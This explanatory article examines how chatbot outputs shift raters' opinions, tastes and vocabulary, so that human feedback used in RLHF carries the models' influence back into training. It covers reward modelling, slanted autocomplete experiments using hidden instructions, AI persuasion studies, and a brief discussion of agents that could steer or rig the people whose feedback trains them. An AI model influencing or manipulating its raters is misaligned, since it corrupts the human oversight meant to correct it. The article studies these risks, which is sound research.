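# How AI outputs reshape human opinions and tastes that are then used to train AI

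## How human feedback trains a model and what makes it independent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from human judgements of their answers. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model then has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. The developer next asks people which of the model's answers they prefer and adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which produces much of the tone and layout that users now expect from a chatbot.

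Many of the people who judge model outputs have spent years reading chatbot answers, drafting letters with chatbots and reading machine-written text online. If this exposure changes what they believe, how they write or what they like, their judgements carry some of the models' influence back into training. Researchers have tested several parts of this feedback loop in experiments with people. There is much less evidence for the loop as a whole, and it comes mostly from mathematical models and simulations.

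### Collecting preferences

A rater is anyone whose judgement of a model's output is used to train or evaluate a model, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Later work builds on a procedure that used paid annotators, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 further prompts.

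A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and for each pair the developer stores the prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected. These records, called preference data, are noisy. Two of OpenAI's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Both answers in a pair can also be wrong, because the rater only chooses the better of the two.

Ordinary users supply feedback too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side, and how other services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. In some applications, companies train models on these clicks, while in others they only use them to compare models.

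A reward model works best on the kind of text it learned from, so developers want comparisons between answers from the current model or its close relatives. To get them, they work in rounds, training the model, collecting new comparisons of its answers, and then training it again. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such stages of collection. A professional rater may therefore spend weeks reading the output of the model being trained.

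### Turning choices into a score

No team of raters could score every answer that a model produces during training. Developers fit a reward model to stand in for them: a language model altered so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption about how that number relates to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

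$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give exactly the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%.

Fitting uses the raters' recorded choices to infer the scores. For each choice, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. It then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss. In the example, each choice of A adds 0.31 to the total and each choice of B adds 1.31. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the total is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

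The training data for a reward model contains prompts, pairs of answers and the rater's choices, but not the reasons for those choices or the rater's reading habits. A rater may choose an answer because it argues clearly or merely because its phrases have become familiar. Both choices produce the same kind of record, and the reward model learns to reward both qualities.

The scores generalise at least somewhat beyond the people who supplied them. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the raters left out, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. This was before ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and most raters had probably read little AI-generated text. A similar result today would be harder to interpret, because raters who have never met may have used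 the same chatbots.

### Training against the score

In the last stage the language model gets a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads anything at this point. OpenAI ran the stage on about 31,000 prompts without a single new label. The quantity to maximise is

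$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this difference. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or give the same high-scoring answer to every prompt. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a lower $\beta$ gives the reward more influence.

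This process can amplify even a slight preference among raters, which is why Juzek and Ward (2025) take seriously a small difference reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. Raters preferred texts with more of the words that models favour by 52.4% to 47.6%, a reward difference of about 0.1 in the formula above.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses the same preference data and Bradley-Terry assumption but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method trains the language model directly, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the frozen copy.

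This later training no longer relies on human preference alone. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Raters' tastes have little influence on whether a proof passes a check, but a great deal on a model's style, tone and handling of contested questions, so those are the areas where the feedback loop between people and models is worth worrying about.

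### The loop through people and the loop through data

Broken into steps, the loop through people runs like this:

1. A model produces output: chat answers, drafts, summaries, articles.
2. People read that output, use it or write with it. This is exposure.
3. Some of those people change in their opinions, their wording or their taste, and the change lasts until they next judge or write something.
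4. A developer collects their judgements as preference data, or their writing as training text.
5. The developer trains a later model on what was collected, and that model's output starts the circle again.

The circle can break at any step. People may read AI outputs without changing their opinions or tastes, or they may change but never rate any outputs. Changes in different raters may also cancel out. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions is evidence for steps 2 and 3 but not for steps 4 and 5, however large the shift.

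The loop through data is simpler. Someone publishes a chatbot's article on a website, a developer gathers the page with millions of others, and the next model trains on it. This can happen without changing anyone's mind, and the text doesn't have to return to the model that wrote it. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses models that train on one another's outputs. The familiar worry is model collapse, in which models produce a narrower range of outputs after repeated training on their own text. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid it by filtering, removing duplicates and mixing in human writing.

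A perfect detector of machine-written text would break the loop through data but do much less about the loop through people. An essay by a student who has picked up a chatbot's phrasing would still pass, because a human wrote it.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models both loops mathematically. In each round, users pick favourites from a set of outputs, using a choice rule that reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two options, and the developer retrains the model on the picks. The users' preferences then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. If that fraction is zero, users still filter the data but their preferences never change, as most earlier work had assumed. The paper also assumes the drift in preferences, citing experiments on AI-assisted writing as support, but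 does not measure it.

The idea that a system can alter the people it learns from is older than chatbots. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictive systems that affect what they predict, lists an "individual feedback loop", in which a decision changes a person's characteristics, which are then used in later training. The review also cites a warning that such loops may have no visible effect until a system has been in use for some time.

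### What independence means

Feedback is independent if the rater would have given the same judgement without any exposure to the model being trained or to models like it. Exposure to other models matters because models resemble one another. A rater who has never used the model being trained, but has written with a competitor's every day for three years, has still been exposed in this sense.

Whether a rating is independent of AI exposure depends on what the rater would have chosen without that exposure, which we can't tell from any single record. Because raters are noisy, the comparison has to be between probabilities. Suppose a rater would have chosen A over B half the time without exposure and now chooses it 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such choices will score A about 0.4 higher than B, whereas one fitted to unexposed raters' choices would score them equally.

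The right way to measure how models change a person's tastes is to compare that person with the same person on the same date in a world without the models, because people also change for other reasons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) addresses the same problem for systems that choose what users see. It proposes a way to estimate, before release, how such a system would shift its users' preferences, but acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check preferences against and that fixed preferences may not exist.

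Work on artificial agents whose users keep correcting the agents' goals provides a precedent for the counterfactual. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that pursues the reward function its users would have arrived at if it had followed a fixed safe policy. The agent therefore gains no reward by influencing its users.

Raters can lose independence in three ways, and these differ in what has gone wrong.

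An answer may sway the rater while they are rating it. For example, a rater judging whether an essay on rent control is balanced might find it persuasive and mark it as balanced because its conclusion now seems obvious. The definition of independence can't be applied literally here, since nobody can judge an answer without reading it. The sensible reading is that the answer must not change the rater's standard, so the rater should reach the same verdict they would have reached by the standard they held before reading.

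Earlier exposure to AI outputs may have permanently changed a rater's opinions or taste in writing. The change then affects every comparison the rater makes, including comparisons between texts that people wrote, even though nothing persuades the rater during the rating. Rating also exposes people to a lot of AI output, and Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's own preferences.

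A rater may also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The label then records the model's judgement, even if AI has not changed the rater's own views. Developers openly do something similar, called AI feedback, which is attractive because it is much cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's at less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but low in bias and model judgements as consistent but high in bias, and cites findings that models favour their own responses when they act as judges. Unlike a developer who chose AI feedback, one who believes the labels are human will not know to check for this bias.

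### A rater who learned something true

For example, a mother asks a chatbot about her baby's cough and learns that honey can cause botulism in infants under a year old. A month later, she compares two answers to a similar question and rejects the one that suggests a spoonful of honey, which she would have picked before. The chatbot's answer has improved her judgement, which by the definition is no longer independent.

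That seems the right result, if an uncomfortable one, because independence concerns where a judgement comes from, not whether it is accurate. Unexposed raters can make independent judgements that are wrong. In the preference data, her choice also looks exactly like that of a rater who learned something false from a chatbot. A developer who takes her vote as confirmation that the model is right about honey counts the model's own claim twice.

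Still, her case differs from plain steering, and an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) helps explain how. A child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends, and can ask only one parent. Banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the parents are known to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and Armstrong and colleagues call the process uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable.

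They also work through an intermediate case. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other thinks, so on average it makes no difference whom the child asks. But whenever the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which parent they ask. Similarly, a model could push half of its raters one way and half the other, leaving the average unchanged while the individual judgements follow the model.

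A further test is whether the mother's verdict would have flipped if the chatbot had told her that honey was safe. It probably would have if she took the chatbot's word, but not if she went on to check with a paediatrician, because her verdict would then depend on the facts about honey. She fails the strict definition either way, since she would never have looked into it without the chatbot. But a developer loses little by training on the checked judgement and risks a good deal by training on the unchecked one. With an acquired taste, a preference that exposure produced whether or not the thing preferred is better, it is much harder to say when the change counts as learning, because there is no comparable expert to ask.

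## How writing and talking with a model shifts people's opinions

People sometimes ask a chatbot for information directly, as when a mother asks about honey. They also encounter models less obviously, when software offers to finish a sentence they have started in an email or document. Researchers have tested both kinds of contact by randomly assigning some people to use a model and then asking everyone for their opinions. These experiments cover only exposure and change, steps 2 and 3 of the loop through people.

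### Writing with a slanted assistant

Earlier work had indicated that slanted writing suggestions can influence what people write in a film or restaurant review. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether they can also change what people think about a public issue. They recruited 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock Reddit discussion. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered a continuation about a second and a half after they paused, which they could accept one word at a time. The suggestions favoured social media for 508 people and criticised it for the other 491 people.

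The slant came from instructions that the writers never saw. Before sending a draft to GPT-3, the software added an instruction at the top to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This instruction failed when writers argued firmly for the other side, because GPT-3 continued their argument. So the researchers had the software insert a second instruction, to write one sentence on the chosen side, just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

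A separate group of 500 judges read the posts and marked whether each sentence argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The average post moved by half a standard deviation. Some of this shift may come from paid participants accepting suggestions to finish sooner, since those who hurried moved more. But people who spent four to six minutes on the task still moved by about a third of a standard deviation, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

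The survey that followed is more relevant to feedback than the posts are. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations towards a critical view. Both effects are small. A random person from the favourable group would hold a more favourable view than a random person from the control group roughly 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The shift in opinion was also less than half the shift in writing, so much of the slant in the posts seems not to have carried over into people's opinions.

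Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who held the opposite view, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About a third of those who shared its view and a fifth of those who opposed it thought it had affected their argument. Jakesch and colleagues also asked people at the end what they had thought before the task, and these recollections differed between the experimental groups by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking raters whether a model has changed their minds is therefore a poor test of independence, because their memory of what they used to think may have shifted too.

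That experiment covered one topic and didn't record participants' opinions before they wrote. Several of the same researchers addressed both gaps in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

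*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. Another group read the model's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without help. A survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than people who had written alone. Reading the fixed list had a weaker effect.

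Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions were also closer to its side. This finding is less certain than the main result, because people who chose to refuse the suggestions may have differed from the control group before they started writing.

The second experiment is the better test of whether individuals changed their minds, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each participant one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant continued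 that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while the control group did not move.

Some participants in this experiment read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Dolan reports that the researchers had expected the early warning to work because similar warnings help against misinformation. Across the study, about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. A developer's notice about model bias at the top of a rating page would probably have little effect.

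### Changed essays are not changed beliefs

Many studies of AI-assisted writing measure only the text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 had no model. Of the 55, 28 avoided the model or generated less than 40% of their text with it, and the other 27 were classed as heavy users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among those without a model. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for instance, would rise to about 51%.

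The trial randomised access to the model but not heavy use. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, which would partly explain why heavy users' essays were neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The questionnaires that Abdulhai and colleagues describe covered attitudes to language models, creativity and writing preferences, but not money, so heavy users may have submitted neutral essays while still believing that money buys happiness. Heavy users said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

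Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison of human and model editing, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the same drafts and comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then represented every version as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks don't outweigh the cons. After a grammar edit by Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the essay concluded that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars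 efficiently and reap their advantages.

That is good evidence that models change the meaning of what they edit, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs of students who never saw the edits changed. The altered text can still end up in AI training data if someone publishes it.

The same thing can happen to judgements, as peer review shows. The 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a commercial detector classed 21% of the reviews as machine-written. Abdulhai and colleagues studied about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one machine-written review. They state in their abstract that the machine-written scores were a full point higher, but the averages in their results are 4.43 for machine-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.3. The reviews differed more in their criteria. Machine-written reviews were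 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while human reviewers more often discussed clarity and relevance. Reviewers who submit machine-written reviews may still care about clarity as much as before, but the conference receives the model's criteria under their names, just as a developer receives a chatbot's choice under a rater's name when the rater copies it.

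Ordinary models can also make writers seem more extreme. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time. Readers who didn't know which version they had judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8). These results may differ from the neutral essays on money because of the instructions, since a model given a stance argues for it, while one given an open question tends to present both sides. This study, too, measured how writers come across, not what they believe.

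### Why opinions move

The two autocomplete studies provide stronger evidence on this point because participants reported their beliefs. The studies do not establish why autocomplete would change someone's mind, and the reason affects which raters a developer needs to worry about.

People may work out what they think partly from what they have written. Someone who has typed or accepted four sentences praising standardised tests might look back at the essay when asked for an opinion and conclude that they are in favour. Or a mismatch between essay and opinion may feel uncomfortable, and the opinion is easier to change because the essay is already finished. In either case, opinions should shift towards the slant of what people wrote, and people who only read the arguments should shift less. The weaker effect of the fixed list fits this prediction. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that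 people who accepted many suggestions were strongly affected, but that could be because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of them.

Suggestions may also replace the arguments that writers would have come up with themselves. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions with a slanted assistant. Several said that when a suggestion appeared while they were still forming a thought, they stopped thinking and started reading. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Others disliked a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the topic it had raised.

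Bhat and colleagues then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their essay were roughly four times as high. In the text that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since GPT-3 was continuing their drafts, and a writer already complaining about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. The researchers say the work is not strictly causal. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are harder to explain this way. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

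If crowding out is the main cause, people who accept no suggestions should shift too, and the first experiment on testing offers some support for this. People who jot down their own points first should also shift less, but none of these studies tested that. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain good arguments, which people find convincing. If so, reading the same arguments in a list should shift opinions about as much, but it did not. That comparison doesn't control for attention, however. A reader can skim a list in half a minute, whereas suggestions appear one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say. Jakesch and colleagues also argue against persuasion because the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the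 first sentence rather than gradually. But the assistant could supply slanted words from the start, so the posts are weak evidence of when the writers' opinions changed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism, and several may operate at once. If opinions shift mainly because of the act of writing, a developer should worry mostly about raters who draft with a model. But if the model's arguments cause most of the shift, raters' opinions can change just from reading answers, which their job requires.

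### Persuasion in conversation

Experiments with chatbots suggest that plain argument accounts for more of the change in people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

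The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, while the models shifted them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

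Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the model that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind. The model's replies had averaged 294 words and begun almost at once, while the debaters' had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the model to a similar length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

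The researchers attribute the models' persuasive advantage to their supplying more information. The experiment supports this but doesn't settle it, because the researchers restricted length and speed together, and a long, instant, fluent reply may also come across as expertise. Either way, the finding raises a concern about collecting feedback, because the answers that raters judge are often long and fluent too, although the models that write them usually aren't told to persuade anyone.

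### Objections to the experiments

Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. But in the 2023 study only about 14% thought it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and the key question did not come directly after the writing. The failed warnings are also evidence against this objection. Telling people that the suggestions are biased reveals much of the study's purpose, so if they were trying to please the researchers, the warning should have changed their answers in one direction or the other. The objection is stronger for the conversation experiments, because someone who rates a policy, hears 14 minutes of argument for it and rates it again can guess the purpose. Politeness may account for some of the 13 points, but participants would presumably be polite to human persuaders too, so it doesn't easily explain why the models did better.

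A bigger problem is that in all of these experiments on belief, researchers had told the model which side to take. Without that instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued firmly for their own view, which hints that an ordinary assistant might reinforce opinions more than replace them. Bhat and colleagues accept that the persuasive effects may depend on an opinionated assistant. Naaman replies, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, that explicit bias built into AI products has become "a very plausible scenario". That may well be right, and it makes the experiments a fair guide to what a company or government could do on purpose. But we can learn little from them about how far today's chatbots move people by default.

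A follow-up by Röttger and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use. They showed nearly 8,000 new readers paragraphs from their writing study, some written by people alone and some by models with no instruction to persuade. The AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. The difference was 2.9 points where the model had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no significant difference where it had changed little. So an unslanted model can produce more persuasive text than the person it is helping. But each paragraph pulled readers towards its writer's position, and writers held different positions, so the effects could largely cancel out across a population. For the feedback loop to drift in one direction, models would have to lean the same way across many users, which this experiment doesn't measure.

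Both autocomplete studies took their final measurement shortly after the writing, so they don't show whether the change in opinion lasted. The earlier survey in the second 2026 experiment recorded only people's starting opinions. The best evidence on duration comes from conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. That is long enough for a rater to carry the remaining shift into their next batch of comparisons.

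A model can affect a person's judgement without having a lasting influence if the person sees its answer while deciding. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased algorithm's answer and could then revise their own. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. A quick judgement about faces is easier to give up than a political opinion, but a rater who sees a model's answer before recording their own is in much the same position as these participants.

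Most raters also use models far more than once, and none of these experiments repeated the exposure over months. A rough calculation shows how the effect could build up. Suppose that each conversation shifts an opinion by one unit and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. For someone who has one such conversation a month, the shift would level off at about 1.7 units just after each conversation and 0.7 just before the next, so even the judgements they made just before a conversation would carry most of a full shift. Real opinions may not add up like this, because people get used to an argument and hear the other side from friends and newspapers between conversations.

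## How people take up the words and style of models

Dated papers and recordings provide a record of people's word choice over years of ordinary chatbot use, which doesn't exist for their opinions. Models' verbal habits are also easy to count. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words that it used especially often, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common in scientific papers. It is harder to tell whether the researchers' own word choice changed too.

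### Why speech is better evidence than writing

A biologist who asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract may publish the word "delve" without having chosen it. But someone who says "delve" in unplanned speech has the word in their active vocabulary, which is the kind of change in a person that step 3 of the loop through people requires.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this change in podcasts. For an expanded version in July 2026, they sampled about 1.4 million English-language episodes published since 2017 and kept those in which at least two speakers took turns. To exclude scripted conversations, they had three listeners rate clips from about 400 episodes by how often the speakers hesitated, corrected themselves or used fillers such as "um". They trained a classifier on these ratings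 that was about 90% accurate, and used it to pick out 824,634 unscripted episodes, or 737,083 hours. They transcribed every episode with the same software, so a change of transcription model could not cause a sudden jump in a word's frequency.

The researchers also needed a measure of which words ChatGPT favours. They had three GPT models polish, improve or clarify thousands of scientific abstracts written by people. For each word, they compared the share of abstracts containing it before editing, $p_{\text{human}}$, with the share after editing, $p_{\text{GPT}}$:

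$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

A word that appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions gets a score of 2.4, and a word equally common in both gets 0. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means editing multiplied its odds of appearing in an abstract by more than 50.

"Delve" might have become more common after 2022 for reasons other than ChatGPT. To estimate how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues combined other words into a synthetic control. They started with words that the models use about as often as people do, and removed the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose monthly frequency had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's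 release, and found the weighted average of these that matched it best. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between the frequency of "delve" and this average after the release.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. When the researchers ran the same procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, none of them departed from its control as sharply. A few enthusiasts weren't responsible either, since the rise was about as large without the ten shows that used the word most. The effect was smaller in other kinds of podcast, and later it reversed:

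| Podcasts | "Delve" against the control, 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

Sports podcasts had no early rise, and the general sample had only a weak one, so the finding is much better established for people who talk about science and technology than for English speakers as a whole.

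"Delve" is also an unusually conspicuous word, so the results for the other words matter more. Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 became more common relative to their controls after the release, 13 of them clearly, while two clearly declined. Use of "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" stayed high after use of "delve" had fallen back. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and the average for the 36 words did not turn upward at any of those dates.

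That is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people speak. We don't know how they picked up the words, because nobody knows which podcasters had used ChatGPT. Some may have got "delve" from colleagues or articles, and a rater who has never opened a chatbot could pick up some of its vocabulary the same way. By spring 2024 "delve" was also well known as a ChatGPT word, so some podcasters may have said it while talking about AI. This can't explain much of the wider pattern, which is nearly as strong without "delve".

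### Picking up words from a chatbot in minutes

In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people to test whether talking with a chatbot is enough to change someone's word choices. They chose 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". Each participant saw nine of the pairs, and the researchers randomly assigned which set of words the chatbot would use.

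Participants first played 12 rounds of a guessing game with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six pictures in text, and the participant had to identify it. The participant then described the right picture aloud. In these descriptions, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time, its synonym 17% of the time, and mostly neither in the remaining cases. They could simply have been repeating the chatbot's word, which they had read moments before.

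After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, the participants described new pictures, with no chatbot present, for another player who might see the descriptions in a future game. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the synonym 23%. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 of the 496 had spotted the pattern. Finally, participants chose which of two words they would prefer to use for each of nine pictures. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

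The last task is the most like a rater's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to such choices would score the chatbot's word about 0.5 higher than its synonym. Both words were familiar and similar in formality, and chance decided which one the chatbot used, so the difference reflects a small acquired taste rather than quality.

The choice of "mug" is only weak evidence that people would come to prefer a chatbot's essay. People had no reason to resist "mug", whereas some may find "delve" pompous however often they read it. They were also choosing a word for their own use, and someone who would rather say "mug" won't necessarily rate an answer lower for using "cup". The order of the tasks may also have strengthened the effect, since participants had just said many of the words aloud and the question about the chatbot's language may have reminded them of it.

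Another limit is that the experiment was a single session with a short break. Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure strengthens a word in long-term memory, but they acknowledge that this design captures only an early signal. A more ordinary explanation is that participants kept using words that had already worked because they were describing pictures for another player of the same game. A test a month later, in a different setting, would distinguish a lasting habit from a convention of the game.

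People pick up words from chatbots and from human conversation partners to a comparable degree, according to Yakura and colleagues. A chatbot's influence differs mainly in reach. Different friends pass on different words, so many of these influences cancel out across a population, but a model with hundreds of millions of users spreads the same words to all of them.

### How much of the vocabulary has moved

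Written text is weaker evidence about people, but it shows how far the models' style has spread in material that later models may train on. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. It tested 14,484 common words for a break in trend at 2022. Of these, 796 surged, including "establish" and "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", rose and then dropped. Computer science changed most, and mathematics hardly changed.

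About 7% of the common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested changed in use, which is a small share. They call the affected vocabulary negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers they studied, but that comparison understates the change, because most of those millions must be names, codes and misprints. Other features of the language changed little. The variety of words within a 50-word stretch showed no significant change of trend in 2022 in any discipline, and the density of technical terms kept rising as it had before.

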